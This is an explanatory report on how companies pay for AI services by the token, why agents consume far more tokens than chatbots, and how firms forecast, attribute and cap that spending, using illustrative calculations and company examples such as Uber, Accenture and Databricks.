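# Corporate AI spending controls and the demand behind the data-centre boom

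## How companies pay for AI and how the money reaches data centres

Companies buy most of their artificial intelligence as a service. Employees, or programs acting for them, send requests over the internet to large language models, which read and write text and computer code. The models run on specialised chips in data centres that other companies own. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train general-purpose models and sell access to them. A company can buy directly from a lab, or it can buy a product with AI built in from a software vendor that pays a lab.

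Many business contracts for AI used to set a fixed fee per employee. In 2026 several of the largest sellers began to charge by usage instead, while companies were urging their staff to use AI as much as possible, and many buyers went over budget. Their payments are also a main source of the revenue from which data-centre builders hope to recover their costs, so how companies pay for AI affects those builders too.

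### Tokens and their prices

AI sellers measure use in tokens, which OpenAI describes in its rate card for large business customers as the small units of information that its models process and generate. In text, a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. The use that sellers measure is inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Training is the earlier, separate work of building the model.

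The meter separates three kinds of token because they cost the seller different amounts. Input tokens are everything the model reads: the question, any instructions and documents that come with it, and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything the model writes, and they cost the most because, as Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, explain, the model has to generate them one at a time. Cached input is text that the model has already processed in a recent request. The seller keeps the result of that processing and reuses it at a steep discount, a practice called prompt caching. The charge for a request is then a plain sum:

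cost = (new input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

The worked examples below assume that a capable model costs $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens, and $0.50 per million cached input tokens, a tenth of the input price. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists several older Claude models at exactly these prices. Current prices vary widely. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, while Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 and $40. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for simple work in bulk, costs $0.10 and $0.50 on shorter prompts. The older Claude Opus 4.1 still costs $15 and $75, so a buyer who switches from it to Opus 5.5 pays about a quarter as much per token. The newest models also have a larger discount on cached input, which costs 5% of the input price or less.

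### Why an agent uses so many more tokens than a chatbot

A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent carries out a task in many steps, such as opening a file, editing a line and running a test, and calls the model at each one. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole history every time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) calls this growing input a "context snowball".

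Some invented but plausible figures show how quickly an agent's token use grows. If an employee asks a chatbot a 500-token question and gets a 500-token answer, the exchange costs one and a half cents at the illustrative price. An agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and work for 50 rounds, each adding 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return the rest. Over the whole run, the model would read 2.95 million tokens, nearly all of which it had already read.

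| Kind of token | Tokens in the run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $5.00 | $0.54 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.50 | $1.42 |
| Output | 25,000 | $25.00 | $0.63 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | | $2.59 |

The run uses about 3,000 times as many tokens as the chat question and costs about 170 times as much. This calculation excludes the small surcharge that some sellers add for storing text in the cache. Without caching, the same run would cost more than $15. The number of tokens read grows faster than the number of rounds, because the agent re-reads all the earlier rounds in each new one. An agent that works for 100 rounds instead of 50 reads 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many.

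Measurements of real agents show the same pattern. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each, and recorded every token. The agents used on average about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. They looked more closely at one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached input accounted for the most tokens and the most dollars at every stage of the work, even though each cached token is cheap. Individual rounds were expensive when the agent brought in something new, such as a long file or a page of test results.

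The multiple depends on the task and the baseline. The programmer Simon Willison quotes much lower figures that Anthropic published in 2025 from its own data. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Those figures were for research tasks, not the repair of large code bases. Agents seem to use many times more tokens than chatbots, but a multiplier from one company's work may not apply to another's.

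Agents also make a company's AI use less dependent on its headcount. A person can type only so many questions in a day. Jeetu Patel, president of the network-equipment maker Cisco, told the Financial Times in June 2026 that a company might run 10, 100 or even 1,000 agents for each human, and that they "just keep working" (*‘We created a monster’*).

### Seat licences and usage-based billing

A seat licence is a fixed fee per user, however much that person uses the product, though sellers often set an upper limit. Usage-based billing charges for the tokens consumed, or for credits that represent them. When somebody uses far more than expected, the seller bears the extra cost under a seat licence, up to any limit, while the customer pays it under usage-based billing.

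Under a seat licence, the vendor bears the cost of heavy use. A developer who starts ten agent runs like the one above on each of 20 working days would use about $517 worth a month at the illustrative price. If the employer pays $40 for the seat, the vendor has to cover the rest of what it costs to serve those runs, though that cost is presumably below the list price. The vendor can absorb this as long as most other users use the product very little. The customer takes the smaller risk of paying for seats nobody uses. With usage-based billing, the employer pays the $517.

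Agents made this arrangement harder for vendors to sustain. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes Anthropic's former business seats, at $40 and $200 a month, as workable only if most users consumed a small fraction of what their subscriptions allowed. Scripts and automated jobs can consume far more than any person, so once customers began to run them on flat-fee accounts, vendors could no longer rely on low average use. Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate buyers, also takes the less charitable but compatible view that vendors used cheap flat fees to attract customers and always meant to change the pricing.

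GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's software code, made the most visible switch to billing by token. Its coding assistant, Copilot, had measured use in "premium requests", so a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said it had been absorbing much of the rising inference cost and could not continue. From 1 June 2026, Copilot plans draw on AI Credits, which GitHub deducts for input, cached and output tokens at each model's listed price.

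A Copilot Business seat still costs $19 a month and an Enterprise seat $39, and each includes credits worth its price. At the illustrative price, $19 pays for about seven of the agent runs described above. GitHub gave existing business customers extra credits in June, July and August, which raised the $19 plan's allowance to $30. Simple code completions remain free, and a company can pool the unused credits of its light users. When the pool is empty, the company must pay for more credits or stop using the features that require them. GitHub also withdrew a feature that had let users who ran out of requests continue with a cheaper model.

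Individual subscribers on annual plans kept the old request system until their plans expired, but each request counted for about three times as much on average, according to Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Orosz wrote that GitHub had heavily subsidised use, charging far less than the same tokens would cost from an AI lab. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* reported that the new bills shocked users who had never seen what heavy use cost.

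Anthropic went further with its business customers, whose new seats include no usage. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing*, reported in April that seats cost $10 a month for business users and $20 for technical staff, with every token billed on top at the list price. Anthropic has since merged the two into a single seat type, with usage still billed separately. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, customers on older contracts switch when they next renew, so the change reaches companies at different times.

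Tarre also reported that customers had to commit to a minimum monthly spend, based on Anthropic's own estimate of their use. The customer pays more if its staff exceed the estimate, but still owes the minimum if they use less. Forrester therefore tells buyers that the usage forecast behind the commitment now matters more than the seat price.

Billing methods also differ. Customers who sign up for Anthropic's plan online buy credits in advance, and when the credits run out, work stops for everybody until someone buys more. Larger customers who buy through its sales staff get a monthly invoice that grows with use unless they have set a limit. OpenAI sells some large customers a shared pool of credits. Its *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* lists "No limit" as the default for spending beyond the pool, so a company that never changes the setting has to pay for whatever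 its agents do.

Anthropic moved Workato, a software company with 1,300 employees, to token-based pricing in May 2026. "Our spend went up 7x the first day," its chief information officer, Carter Busse, told the Financial Times. "User-based pricing shelters you." Busse gave no dollar figures, and one day is a short time to measure. But staff presumably did much the same work that day as the day before, so most of the increase must have come from the new pricing rather than heavier use.

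Workato says its use had already jumped 700% within two weeks of connecting Claude to its sales, support and data systems, which LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, dates to October 2025. Workato paid a flat fee for months afterwards, so it did not see the cost of the extra use. A lab's revenue can therefore rise sharply after a switch to metering even if its customers use AI no more than before.

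Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a future in which AI is a utility like electricity or water that people buy "from us on a meter" (quoted in Angelo, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, 2026). At Anthropic, metered token consumption already brought in most of the third-quarter revenue, and subscriptions a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

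### Where the dollar goes next

A company can pay an AI lab directly, through its cloud provider, or through a software vendor such as GitHub, which buys model access from labs and resells it. For some customers who pay through a cloud provider, Anthropic meters use by the hour and reports it to Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace. The charge then appears as one line on the customer's cloud bill.

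The lab spends much of what it receives on computing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, calculates from Anthropic's filings that computing and infrastructure cost about 58 cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (revenue was 1.72 times the cost), up from about 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity, which turned a second-quarter operating profit into a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 58 cents covers more than answering customers' requests, so it is not the cost of serving a dollar's worth of tokens.

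Most of that money goes to data-centre operators. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers (Meta builds mainly for its own use). Smaller firms that rent out AI computing, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds and usually rely on borrowed money. When a lab signs a contract for several years of computing, the operator adds the contract's value to its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned.

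A data-centre operator has to buy chips, buildings and power equipment before it can rent anything out. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure. The chipmaker records its sale at once, but the operator spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the asset, which is called depreciation. A $30,000 server with an expected life of five years, for example, adds $6,000 a year to the operator's costs. Customers' payments therefore help to pay back whoever bought the chips earlier, and where the operator borrowed, part of the money goes to lenders as interest and repayment.

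### Counting the same dollar more than once

When a company pays for AI, the money passes through several firms, and each reports what it receives as revenue. Suppose a company pays a software vendor one dollar for an AI feature. The vendor pays 60 cents of that to a lab. The lab spends 58% of its share, about 35 cents, on rented computing, and 20 cents of the rent goes towards chips. Only the 58% comes from a real company's accounts. The other figures are illustrative, and the example simplifies the timing of the chip purchase.

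| Firm | Revenue it reports | Paid to the next firm | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| AI lab | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.25 |
| Cloud operator | $0.35 | $0.20 | $0.15 |
| Chipmaker | $0.20 | – | $0.20 |
| Sum | $2.15 | | $1.00 |

The four revenues add up to $2.15 of "AI revenue", although the customer paid one dollar. Counting only what final customers pay gives the correct total of one dollar, as does adding up what each firm keeps after paying the others. Any estimate of AI revenue that adds a lab's sales to its cloud supplier's needs correcting for this double counting.

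Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline revenue figures measure slightly different things because the two labs record some sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), published in September. OpenAI at that time recorded only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which firm controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its own share would lower the company's revenue by about 6 to 10%.

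Money also flows the other way, from suppliers to labs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* names Google and Amazon as the sellers in Anthropic's two largest computing arrangements, and both companies have also invested in Anthropic. Google holds roughly 14% of it and in April 2026 committed up to $40 billion more, including $10 billion immediately, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia made their own investment commitments in late 2025. If Anthropic spends a dollar of Google's investment on Google's computers, Google reports a dollar of cloud revenue even though no company outside the chain has bought anything.

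## Forecasting an AI budget and tracking who spends it

A company that pays by the token learns what its AI cost only after its staff have used it, yet most companies set annual budgets. The finance department therefore has to estimate how much work staff will give to AI and what each task will cost. During the year it also needs to know which teams are spending the money, so it can correct the estimate and decide who pays. Seat licences made both jobs easy, since the bill was the number of seats times the fee per seat.

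### The forecast formula

The basic forecast multiplies four quantities:

monthly cost = users × tasks per user per month × tokens per task × price per token

A task here means one complete job for an agent, such as fixing a bug, however many times the agent calls the model. New input, cached input and output have different prices, so the last two terms stand for a sum of three products, each an amount multiplied by its price. The charge for a single request is calculated the same way.

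Suppose an average coding task uses 1.5 million input tokens, 80% of them from the cache, and 30,000 output tokens. At the illustrative prices from the previous section, such a task costs $2.85.

| Kind of token | Tokens per task | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 300,000 | $5.00 | $1.50 |
| Cached input | 1,200,000 | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Output | 30,000 | $25.00 | $0.75 |
| Total | 1,530,000 | | $2.85 |

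Pricing all the input at the uncached rate of $5 gives a forecast of $8.25 a task, nearly three times the true cost. Pricing it all at the cached rate gives $1.50, a little over half the true cost.

If 1,000 engineers each give agents 15 such tasks a day, the company pays $855,000 for 300,000 tasks in a month of 20 working days. If finance had set the annual budget when engineers were handing over five tasks a day, it would have allowed $285,000 a month, or $3.42 million for the year. At the new rate, that money lasts four months, about as long as Uber's AI budget for 2026 lasted. This can happen without anyone being careless, since each engineer spends $42.75 a day, an amount few managers would query.

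The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Cost per task | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $2.85 | $855,000 |
| 25 tasks a day instead of 15 | $2.85 | $1,425,000 |
| Half the input from the cache instead of 80% | $4.88 | $1,462,500 |
| Twice as much output | $3.60 | $1,080,000 |
| A model with prices twice as high | $5.70 | $1,710,000 |

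The bill depends heavily on the share of input that comes from the cache. If the cache stopped working well, the bill would rise by 71% even if engineers did the same number of tasks with the same number of tokens.

For products that combine a seat fee with metered use, the forecast also depends on whether the fee covers any usage. GitHub Copilot returns the seat fee as credits, so a company pays the greater of its total seat fees and the value of its use. Anthropic's newer business seats include no usage, so the company pays for use on top of the fee. Microsoft prices Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, in a similar way. Each user needs a licence that starts at $30 a month, and the employer then pays for use, according to 张, in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, an article from the Chinese financial press.

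### Which inputs are hardest to predict

The number of users is the easiest input to estimate, and the number of working days is nearly as easy. So far, agents have mostly not complicated this by working through nights and weekends. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US businesses. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) examines when businesses use their tokens. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of a week's tokens. Its share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, when it was about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

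So a forecast based on people and working days should suit most companies, with some allowance for holidays. It suits customer-service agents less well because their workload depends on how many customers write in. For these agents, a company would do better to replace the first two terms of the formula with the expected number of conversations.

Tasks per user is much harder to forecast, partly because employers have been pushing it up. Amazon ranked employees on a leaderboard by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Amazon scrapped its leaderboard after it found that staff were using computing power just to climb the rankings, 张 writes. Meta has also dropped its leaderboard, and by June it was capping what staff could use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin,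 2026). Months of use under a leaderboard make a poor baseline for the following year, because some of those tokens went on work that nobody needed and a forecaster can't easily tell how many.

Spending also varies enormously between users. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* reports that some Microsoft employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on tokens, while the median was $300. That median comes from a tiny percentage of Microsoft's workers, so it may not hold for the whole company. The formula needs the mean rather than the median, because a few heavy users can raise the total far above what a typical user's spending would suggest. If 990 of 1,000 engineers spend $300 a month and the other ten spend $20,000 each, the total is $497,000, and those ten people account for 40% of it. Multiplying the median by 1,000 would give a budget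 of $300,000.

The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses, which is hard to predict. In a leaked recording of an internal meeting at the consulting firm Accenture, staff acknowledged that they had very little way to predict what a task would cost, Tom's Hardware reported. Much of the difficulty arises because an agent re-reads a growing history, so twice as many rounds take far more than twice as many tokens. Neither the engineer nor the agent can predict at the start whether a bug will take 50 rounds or 100 to fix. A company can at least measure the average by recording every token over a few hundred ordinary tasks. That average should be far steadier than the cost of any one task, as long as the mix of work stays the same.

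Sellers publish their prices, but the price a company pays per token depends on which models its staff choose. In mid-2026 a million input tokens cost $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to HCAMag's *Atlassian introduces new 'AI wallets' to employees*. An engineer could therefore double the input bill by changing one setting to switch from Sol to Fable.

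The average price across the businesses in Ramp's data fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 about six months later, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and some businesses had made cheaper models the default. The tokens in the worked example cost $1.86 per million on average. At $0.68, the same task would cost about $1.04. A company that budgeted at the old price might therefore have spent less than it planned, unless the number of tasks grew faster than the price fell.

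Sellers can also start to meter features that used to come with the subscription. On 3 December 2026, Atlassian, which makes project-management software, began to enforce monthly allowances on its Rovo AI features and charge for use above them. It meters Rovo credits and automation steps separately, and more complex interactions use more credits. Extra usage is on by default, but administrators can cap it or switch it off. TechRepublic's *Atlassian Will Meter Rovo and Automation Dec. 3* advised IT teams to measure their usual use before the change. A company that didn't would have to set its first budget for these features without knowing how much its staff use them.

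Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest errors compound. If the number of users, the tasks per user and the tokens per task are each 44% above forecast, the bill triples. *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, a 404 Media article based on leaked internal messages and screenshots from several large firms, including Atlassian, mentions at least one company whose monthly AI bill had tripled to more than $15 million. That company was therefore spending about $10 million a month more than before.

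A range therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. If each of those three inputs could plausibly come in anywhere from 20% below forecast to 44% above it, the $855,000 bill could be anything from about $440,000 to about $2.6 million. The bill would reach either end only if all three inputs missed in the same direction, but they might well do so because a more capable agent attracts more users, who give it more and longer tasks. Rerunning the forecast every month with actual figures narrows the range quickly.

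### Comparing a forecast with what other companies spend

A company with no history of AI spending may use other companies' spending as a benchmark. Ramp publishes the most widely quoted benchmark. It uses anonymised card and bill payments from more than 70,000 US businesses to calculate each firm's AI spending per employee, then reports the median for all firms, the top 10% and the top 1%. The first column below comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (June 2026), and the second from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

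| AI spending per employee per month | June 2026 report | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | about $10,200 |
| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

The median firm spends less than $19 per employee, the price of a Copilot seat, while the heaviest spenders pay more than 600 times the median. The worked example, at $855 per engineer, is close to the top 10%. But Ramp divides spending by all employees, so if engineers were only a fifth of the staff and the firm spent nothing on AI for the rest, its figure would be $171.

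The figure for the top 1% attracts the most attention and is the least reliable of the three. It covers about 700 of 70,000 firms and changes a great deal from month to month. Ramp first put July at about $7,400, then raised it to about $8,000 when late transactions arrived. It next reported a fall of 9.7% in August, to $7,205, and suggested summer holidays as one harmless cause. October's $10,200 was 9% above September, which puts September at about $9,400, some 30% above the first estimate for August. A budget based on a single month could have been far too high or too low.

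It is also unclear how much of this money pays for employees' own use. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions and coding agents as AI spending, but also rented AI chips and the tokens a firm buys directly for its software. A ten-person start-up that spends $100,000 a month on tokens to serve customers of its AI product would therefore have AI spending of $10,000 per employee a month, even if its staff never used AI themselves. Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, so it probably includes some start-ups like this. That makes the top 1% a poor guide to how much an ordinary company should budget for an engineer's AI use.

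The lower end of Ramp's figures looks more solid because a survey that used a different method found similar spending. The Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms how much they expected to spend on AI in 2026. More than half said $200 or less per employee, and the median firm in Ramp's October data would spend $196 over a year. The top tenth of firms in the survey planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee. This is consistent with Ramp's figure of $801 a month, which is the middle of its top tenth rather than the minimum. Extreme answers made the survey's average misleading. Before the economists limited the influence of those answers, the average was $3,108, more than 15 times what most firms expected to spend.

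Ramp now also divides spending by department. In October, engineering accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. A company that forecasts only its engineers' spending might miss the part of its bill that is growing fastest.

### Finding out who spent the money

The simplest invoice from an AI seller shows one total for the whole account. To divide that total among its teams, a company usually starts with its API keys, the secret strings of characters that programs send with every request so that the seller knows which account to charge. If each team has its own key, the seller's records show what each one spent, which nobody can work out afterwards if the teams share a key.

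A key identifies the team but not the purpose of the work. Programs can therefore tag their requests with the project, the client or the kind of task. If people forget to add tags, the spending ends up in an "other" category that no manager feels responsible for. A company can prevent this by rejecting untagged requests.

Larger companies often send all their AI requests through a gateway, which is software that sits between their staff and the AI sellers. For each request, the gateway records the user, the model, the tag and the number of new input, cached input and output tokens, then passes the request on. It can calculate the cost immediately and refuse requests from anyone who has no budget left. Microsoft and Databricks, a data-software company, both sell gateways that monitor use and enforce limits, 张 reports. A gateway is useful even to a company that doesn't want limits. Databricks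 sets no cap on its engineers' AI budgets, according to its head of engineering, Nikita Shamgunov.

A gateway records only the requests that pass through it, so it misses those that employees make in a seller's own app and those from AI features inside other software, such as Atlassian's Rovo. A company can estimate the gap by comparing the gateway's total with its invoices. If the gateway logged $700,000 in a month and the invoices came to $855,000, then 18% of the spending bypassed the gateway. Full logs also raise privacy concerns because they would include everything employees typed, but a company can count tokens without keeping the text.

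Sellers bill in different units, such as tokens, credits and hours, and lay out their invoices differently. The FinOps Foundation, an industry body for people who manage cloud computing spending, publishes a common format for billing data called FOCUS. It uses the same name for the same kind of charge, so a company can combine bills from several suppliers in one table. The company still has to work out what each supplier's credits bought.

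Most companies then display the results on a dashboard and set alerts, commonly for when spending reaches 80% of the month's budget. This works badly if spending is far above plan, because billing data often arrives hours or a day late. In the worked example, the monthly budget was $285,000 and the engineers were spending $42,750 every working day. They would reach 80% of the budget early on the sixth day, but if the data were a day old, the alert would go out early on the seventh, when they had already spent 95%. An alert on daily spending would work much better. The plan allowed $14,250 a day, so the first day's figures would show spending at three times the plan, with more than 80% of the budget still unspent.

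Automated work can run up a large bill even between daily checks. Suppose a faulty script keeps 50 agents busy all night, and each finishes a $2.85 task every ten minutes. The work would cost $855 an hour, or about $10,000 by morning. Only a control that acts on live data, such as a gateway, would catch the problem in time.

Each team's total shows how much it spends but not how well. Cost per finished task is a more useful measure. It divides everything spent on a kind of work by the number of results that somebody accepted. If each attempt by a coding agent costs $2.85 and engineers keep six out of every ten changes, each accepted change costs $4.75. An agent that costs half as much per attempt but succeeds a quarter of the time would cost $5.70 per accepted change. The measure leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work, which can easily cost more than the tokens.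 It also depends on an honest definition of "finished". Counts of accepted code changes or resolved customer complaints are harder to inflate than counts of documents written.

### Who pays inside the company

Once a company knows who is spending money on AI, it has to decide whose budget to charge. It can pay for everything from a central pool, divide a fixed sum among departments, or pay for a basic allowance centrally and charge the rest to projects.

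A central pool is the easiest to run, and light users leave more for heavy users, but the people who start expensive jobs don't bear the cost. The bank Citi pools its AI credits across the whole organisation, according to Nolan (2026), *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*, which retells 404 Media's reporting. Citi warned employees that heavy users were drawing more from the shared supply and urged them to pick less powerful models where they could. On 24 June 2026 it switched off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for all staff, including light users, and blamed those models for most of the increase in consumption. A company that has a single pool and doesn't charge individual users has few gentler options.

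Dividing the AI budget by department lets someone who knows the work decide how to spend it. A head of engineering with $500,000 a month can judge whether a large migration of old code is worth half of it, which a finance department cannot easily do. But the right shares are hard to choose. In Ramp's data, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of spending in four months, so an annual allocation fixed in June would have left support short by October. Departments may also spend what remains at the end of the year to protect the next year's allocation, as they do with other budgets.

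Atlassian sets an allocation for each engineer, a monthly "AI wallet" of $500 to $2,000, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian puts its engineers on an AI budget*. Engineers get a warning when they are close to the limit, and the wallet stops working when the money runs out. At $2.85 a task, the smallest wallet pays for about 175 tasks a month and the largest for about 700, compared with 300 per engineer in the worked example. The wallets give Atlassian's finance department a firm ceiling on this part of its bill, equal to their combined value.

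Accenture chose an allowance with chargeback, which bills a shared cost to the team or project that caused it. (Some companies first try "showback", in which teams see their costs but do not pay them.) In October, *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026) described the internal notice that set out the rules. Since 1 October 2026, Accenture has centrally funded $29 of Claude use per person per month. Anyone who needs more has to find a project or team to pay for it through a Work Breakdown Structure. *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month* (Stan, 2026) explains that this is the firm's budget code for a specific project or team.

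The $29 limit applies to what the head office pays, not to what an employee may use. That amount would buy about ten of the tasks in the worked example. Some employees had been using $500 to $1,000 worth a month, and they can continue if a project covers the difference. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Accenture makes AI available to all its people and wants "the right tool for the right work". A budget code does not guarantee access, because Accenture periodically reviews licences and may move them to other staff. One employee reported losing access altogether.

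The arrangement makes the central budget easy to forecast. Accenture has about 799,000 people, so even if all of them had a licence and used the full $29, the head office would pay about $23 million a month. The uncertain part of the bill moves to the projects, whose managers know what the work is worth and can perhaps pass the cost on to clients. This suits a consulting firm, whose staff already record their time by project. A company whose engineers all work on one product would gain less from it.

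Chargeback also changes how people behave, sometimes in ways the finance department did not intend. Accenture's Premium plan includes $250 of token use a week, or more than $1,000 a month. After the notice went out, some employees tried to upgrade to it so their projects would not have to pay. One of them, with costs above $500 a month, asked how to speed up the upgrade because of the "significant impact on project costs". If Accenture granted every such request, the spending would return to the central budget.

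Another employee had been using Claude heavily to build and test a tool for several clients. A budget code belongs to one project or team, so either one project or team pays for a tool that others will also use, or somebody has to decide how to split the bill. Tagging usage by client would help assign the cost of testing, which may differ from client to client, but would not settle who should pay for the parts that all the clients share.

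## Limiting what employees may spend

A spending cap limits what a person, team or tool may spend in a given period. Unlike chargeback, which only gives managers a reason to watch what their teams spend, a cap stops people from starting expensive jobs. Caps were common by June 2026. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes conversations with more than 50 companies, most of which had set a hard cap. Monthly budgets ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars per employee, and the companies were not converging on a typical figure.

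### Kinds of limit

A hard cap cuts people off when they reach it, while a soft cap only prompts somebody to look at the spending. At a cybersecurity company that Huang and colleagues spoke to, the guideline is $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. People who go over can keep working, but their manager gets an alert and is supposed to talk to them about it. The company saves money only if those conversations change what people do.

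Limits per person are easy to explain, but they ignore how much people's work differs. With a limit per team, a manager can let one engineer spend $5,000 on a big migration while the others spend little. GitHub sells a version of this for Copilot. *Cost centers now support AI credit pools* (2026) describes how a company can restrict each cost centre, such as a department, to the credits included with its own licences. A team with 50 Business seats at $19 each could then use $950 of included credits a month, but none from another team's seats. A large US airline sets its limits by project instead. Its finance team sets aside part of each project's expected revenue for expenses such as travel and contractors, and tokens now come out of the same money.

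The period a spending limit covers matters as much as the amount. A monthly limit lets people spend heavily on a busy day and spend less later, but a faulty script can use up the whole month's money in an afternoon. A daily limit stops the script sooner, but it also stops an engineer who has one big job to finish.

Databricks started with a single monthly limit, which worked poorly. *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend*, by Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, gives $500 as an illustrative figure. Engineers had to file a request to raise the limit, and between 500 and 1,000 of them hit it every month. Each increase was permanent, so an engineer who had needed a high limit for one project could still make a very expensive mistake a year later.

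Databricks now uses two limits together:

limit today = the smaller of (spending this month up to the last daily reset + one daily increment) and (monthly maximum)

Suppose the monthly maximum is $2,000, the daily increment is $200, and an engineer has spent $900 by the middle of the month. The engineer then leaves the faulty script from the previous section running, at $855 an hour. It reaches the daily limit after 14 minutes. With only the monthly limit, it would run for 77 minutes and use up the remaining $1,100, and the engineer would have nothing left for the rest of the month. (A scheduled job at Databricks can also raise the daily limit once a day without anyone asking, so the loss might be $400 rather than $200.)

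The two limits also have different rules for exceptions. An engineer who reaches the daily limit can raise it immediately by clicking a button to confirm that the spending is intentional, which an unattended script can't do. To exceed the monthly maximum, the engineer needs a manager's approval, which lasts for the length of the project, typically one, three or six months.

A company can also ban particular models. Citi switched off three expensive models for all staff in June. The US aerospace manufacturer with the $250 cap in Huang and colleagues' account turned off Claude Opus 4.8 and a feature called Fast Mode, which it considered unnecessary. A ban lowers the price per token quickly, but staff can still use as many tokens of the cheaper models as they like. A ban also affects somebody who needs the best model twice a month as much as somebody who runs it all day on routine work.

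A ban is easier to defend if the company has tested the model first. Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues report in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* that the payments company Stripe never offered its staff Opus 4.7, because it found that the model cost more than Opus 4.6 without giving meaningfully better results. One e-commerce company told Orosz that it had banned every model *below* Opus 4.7 for coding, since a slight error in live software could lead to hours of work. Both companies might be right, because mistakes do more harm in some software than in others.

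A gentler option is to change the default model and let people switch back. A travel-technology company with 800 engineers moved everybody from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and anyone who wants Opus now has to select it.

### Uber's year

Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools as much as possible, particularly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and set up leaderboards. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, describes rankings of individual software engineers, while Angelo describes a ranking of teams by total use. In April the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that Uber had already spent its AI budget for 2026. According to most accounts, this took four months, though Orosz says three.

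Uber then set a cap, which a spokesperson confirmed on 2 June. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), an employee may spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. The cap applies only to agentic coding tools, such as Claude Code and Cursor. The American Bazaar reported that employees can track their own use on a dashboard and exceed the limit with permission.

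This is a generous limit. It would cover about 526 of the $2.85 tasks in the previous section's forecast, in which the average engineer ran 300 a month. If an engineer actively uses two tools, as Willison (2026) assumed, they could spend up to $36,000 a year without an exception. That is about 11% of the $330,000 median yearly pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. Willison thought the cap was a rational response, and pointed out that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

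Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, raised a different worry in a podcast interview in May. He said it was very hard to connect the growing use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, and without it the spending "becomes harder to justify". A cap limits what Uber can lose if the work turns out to be worth little, but it doesn't help Uber find out how much the work is worth.

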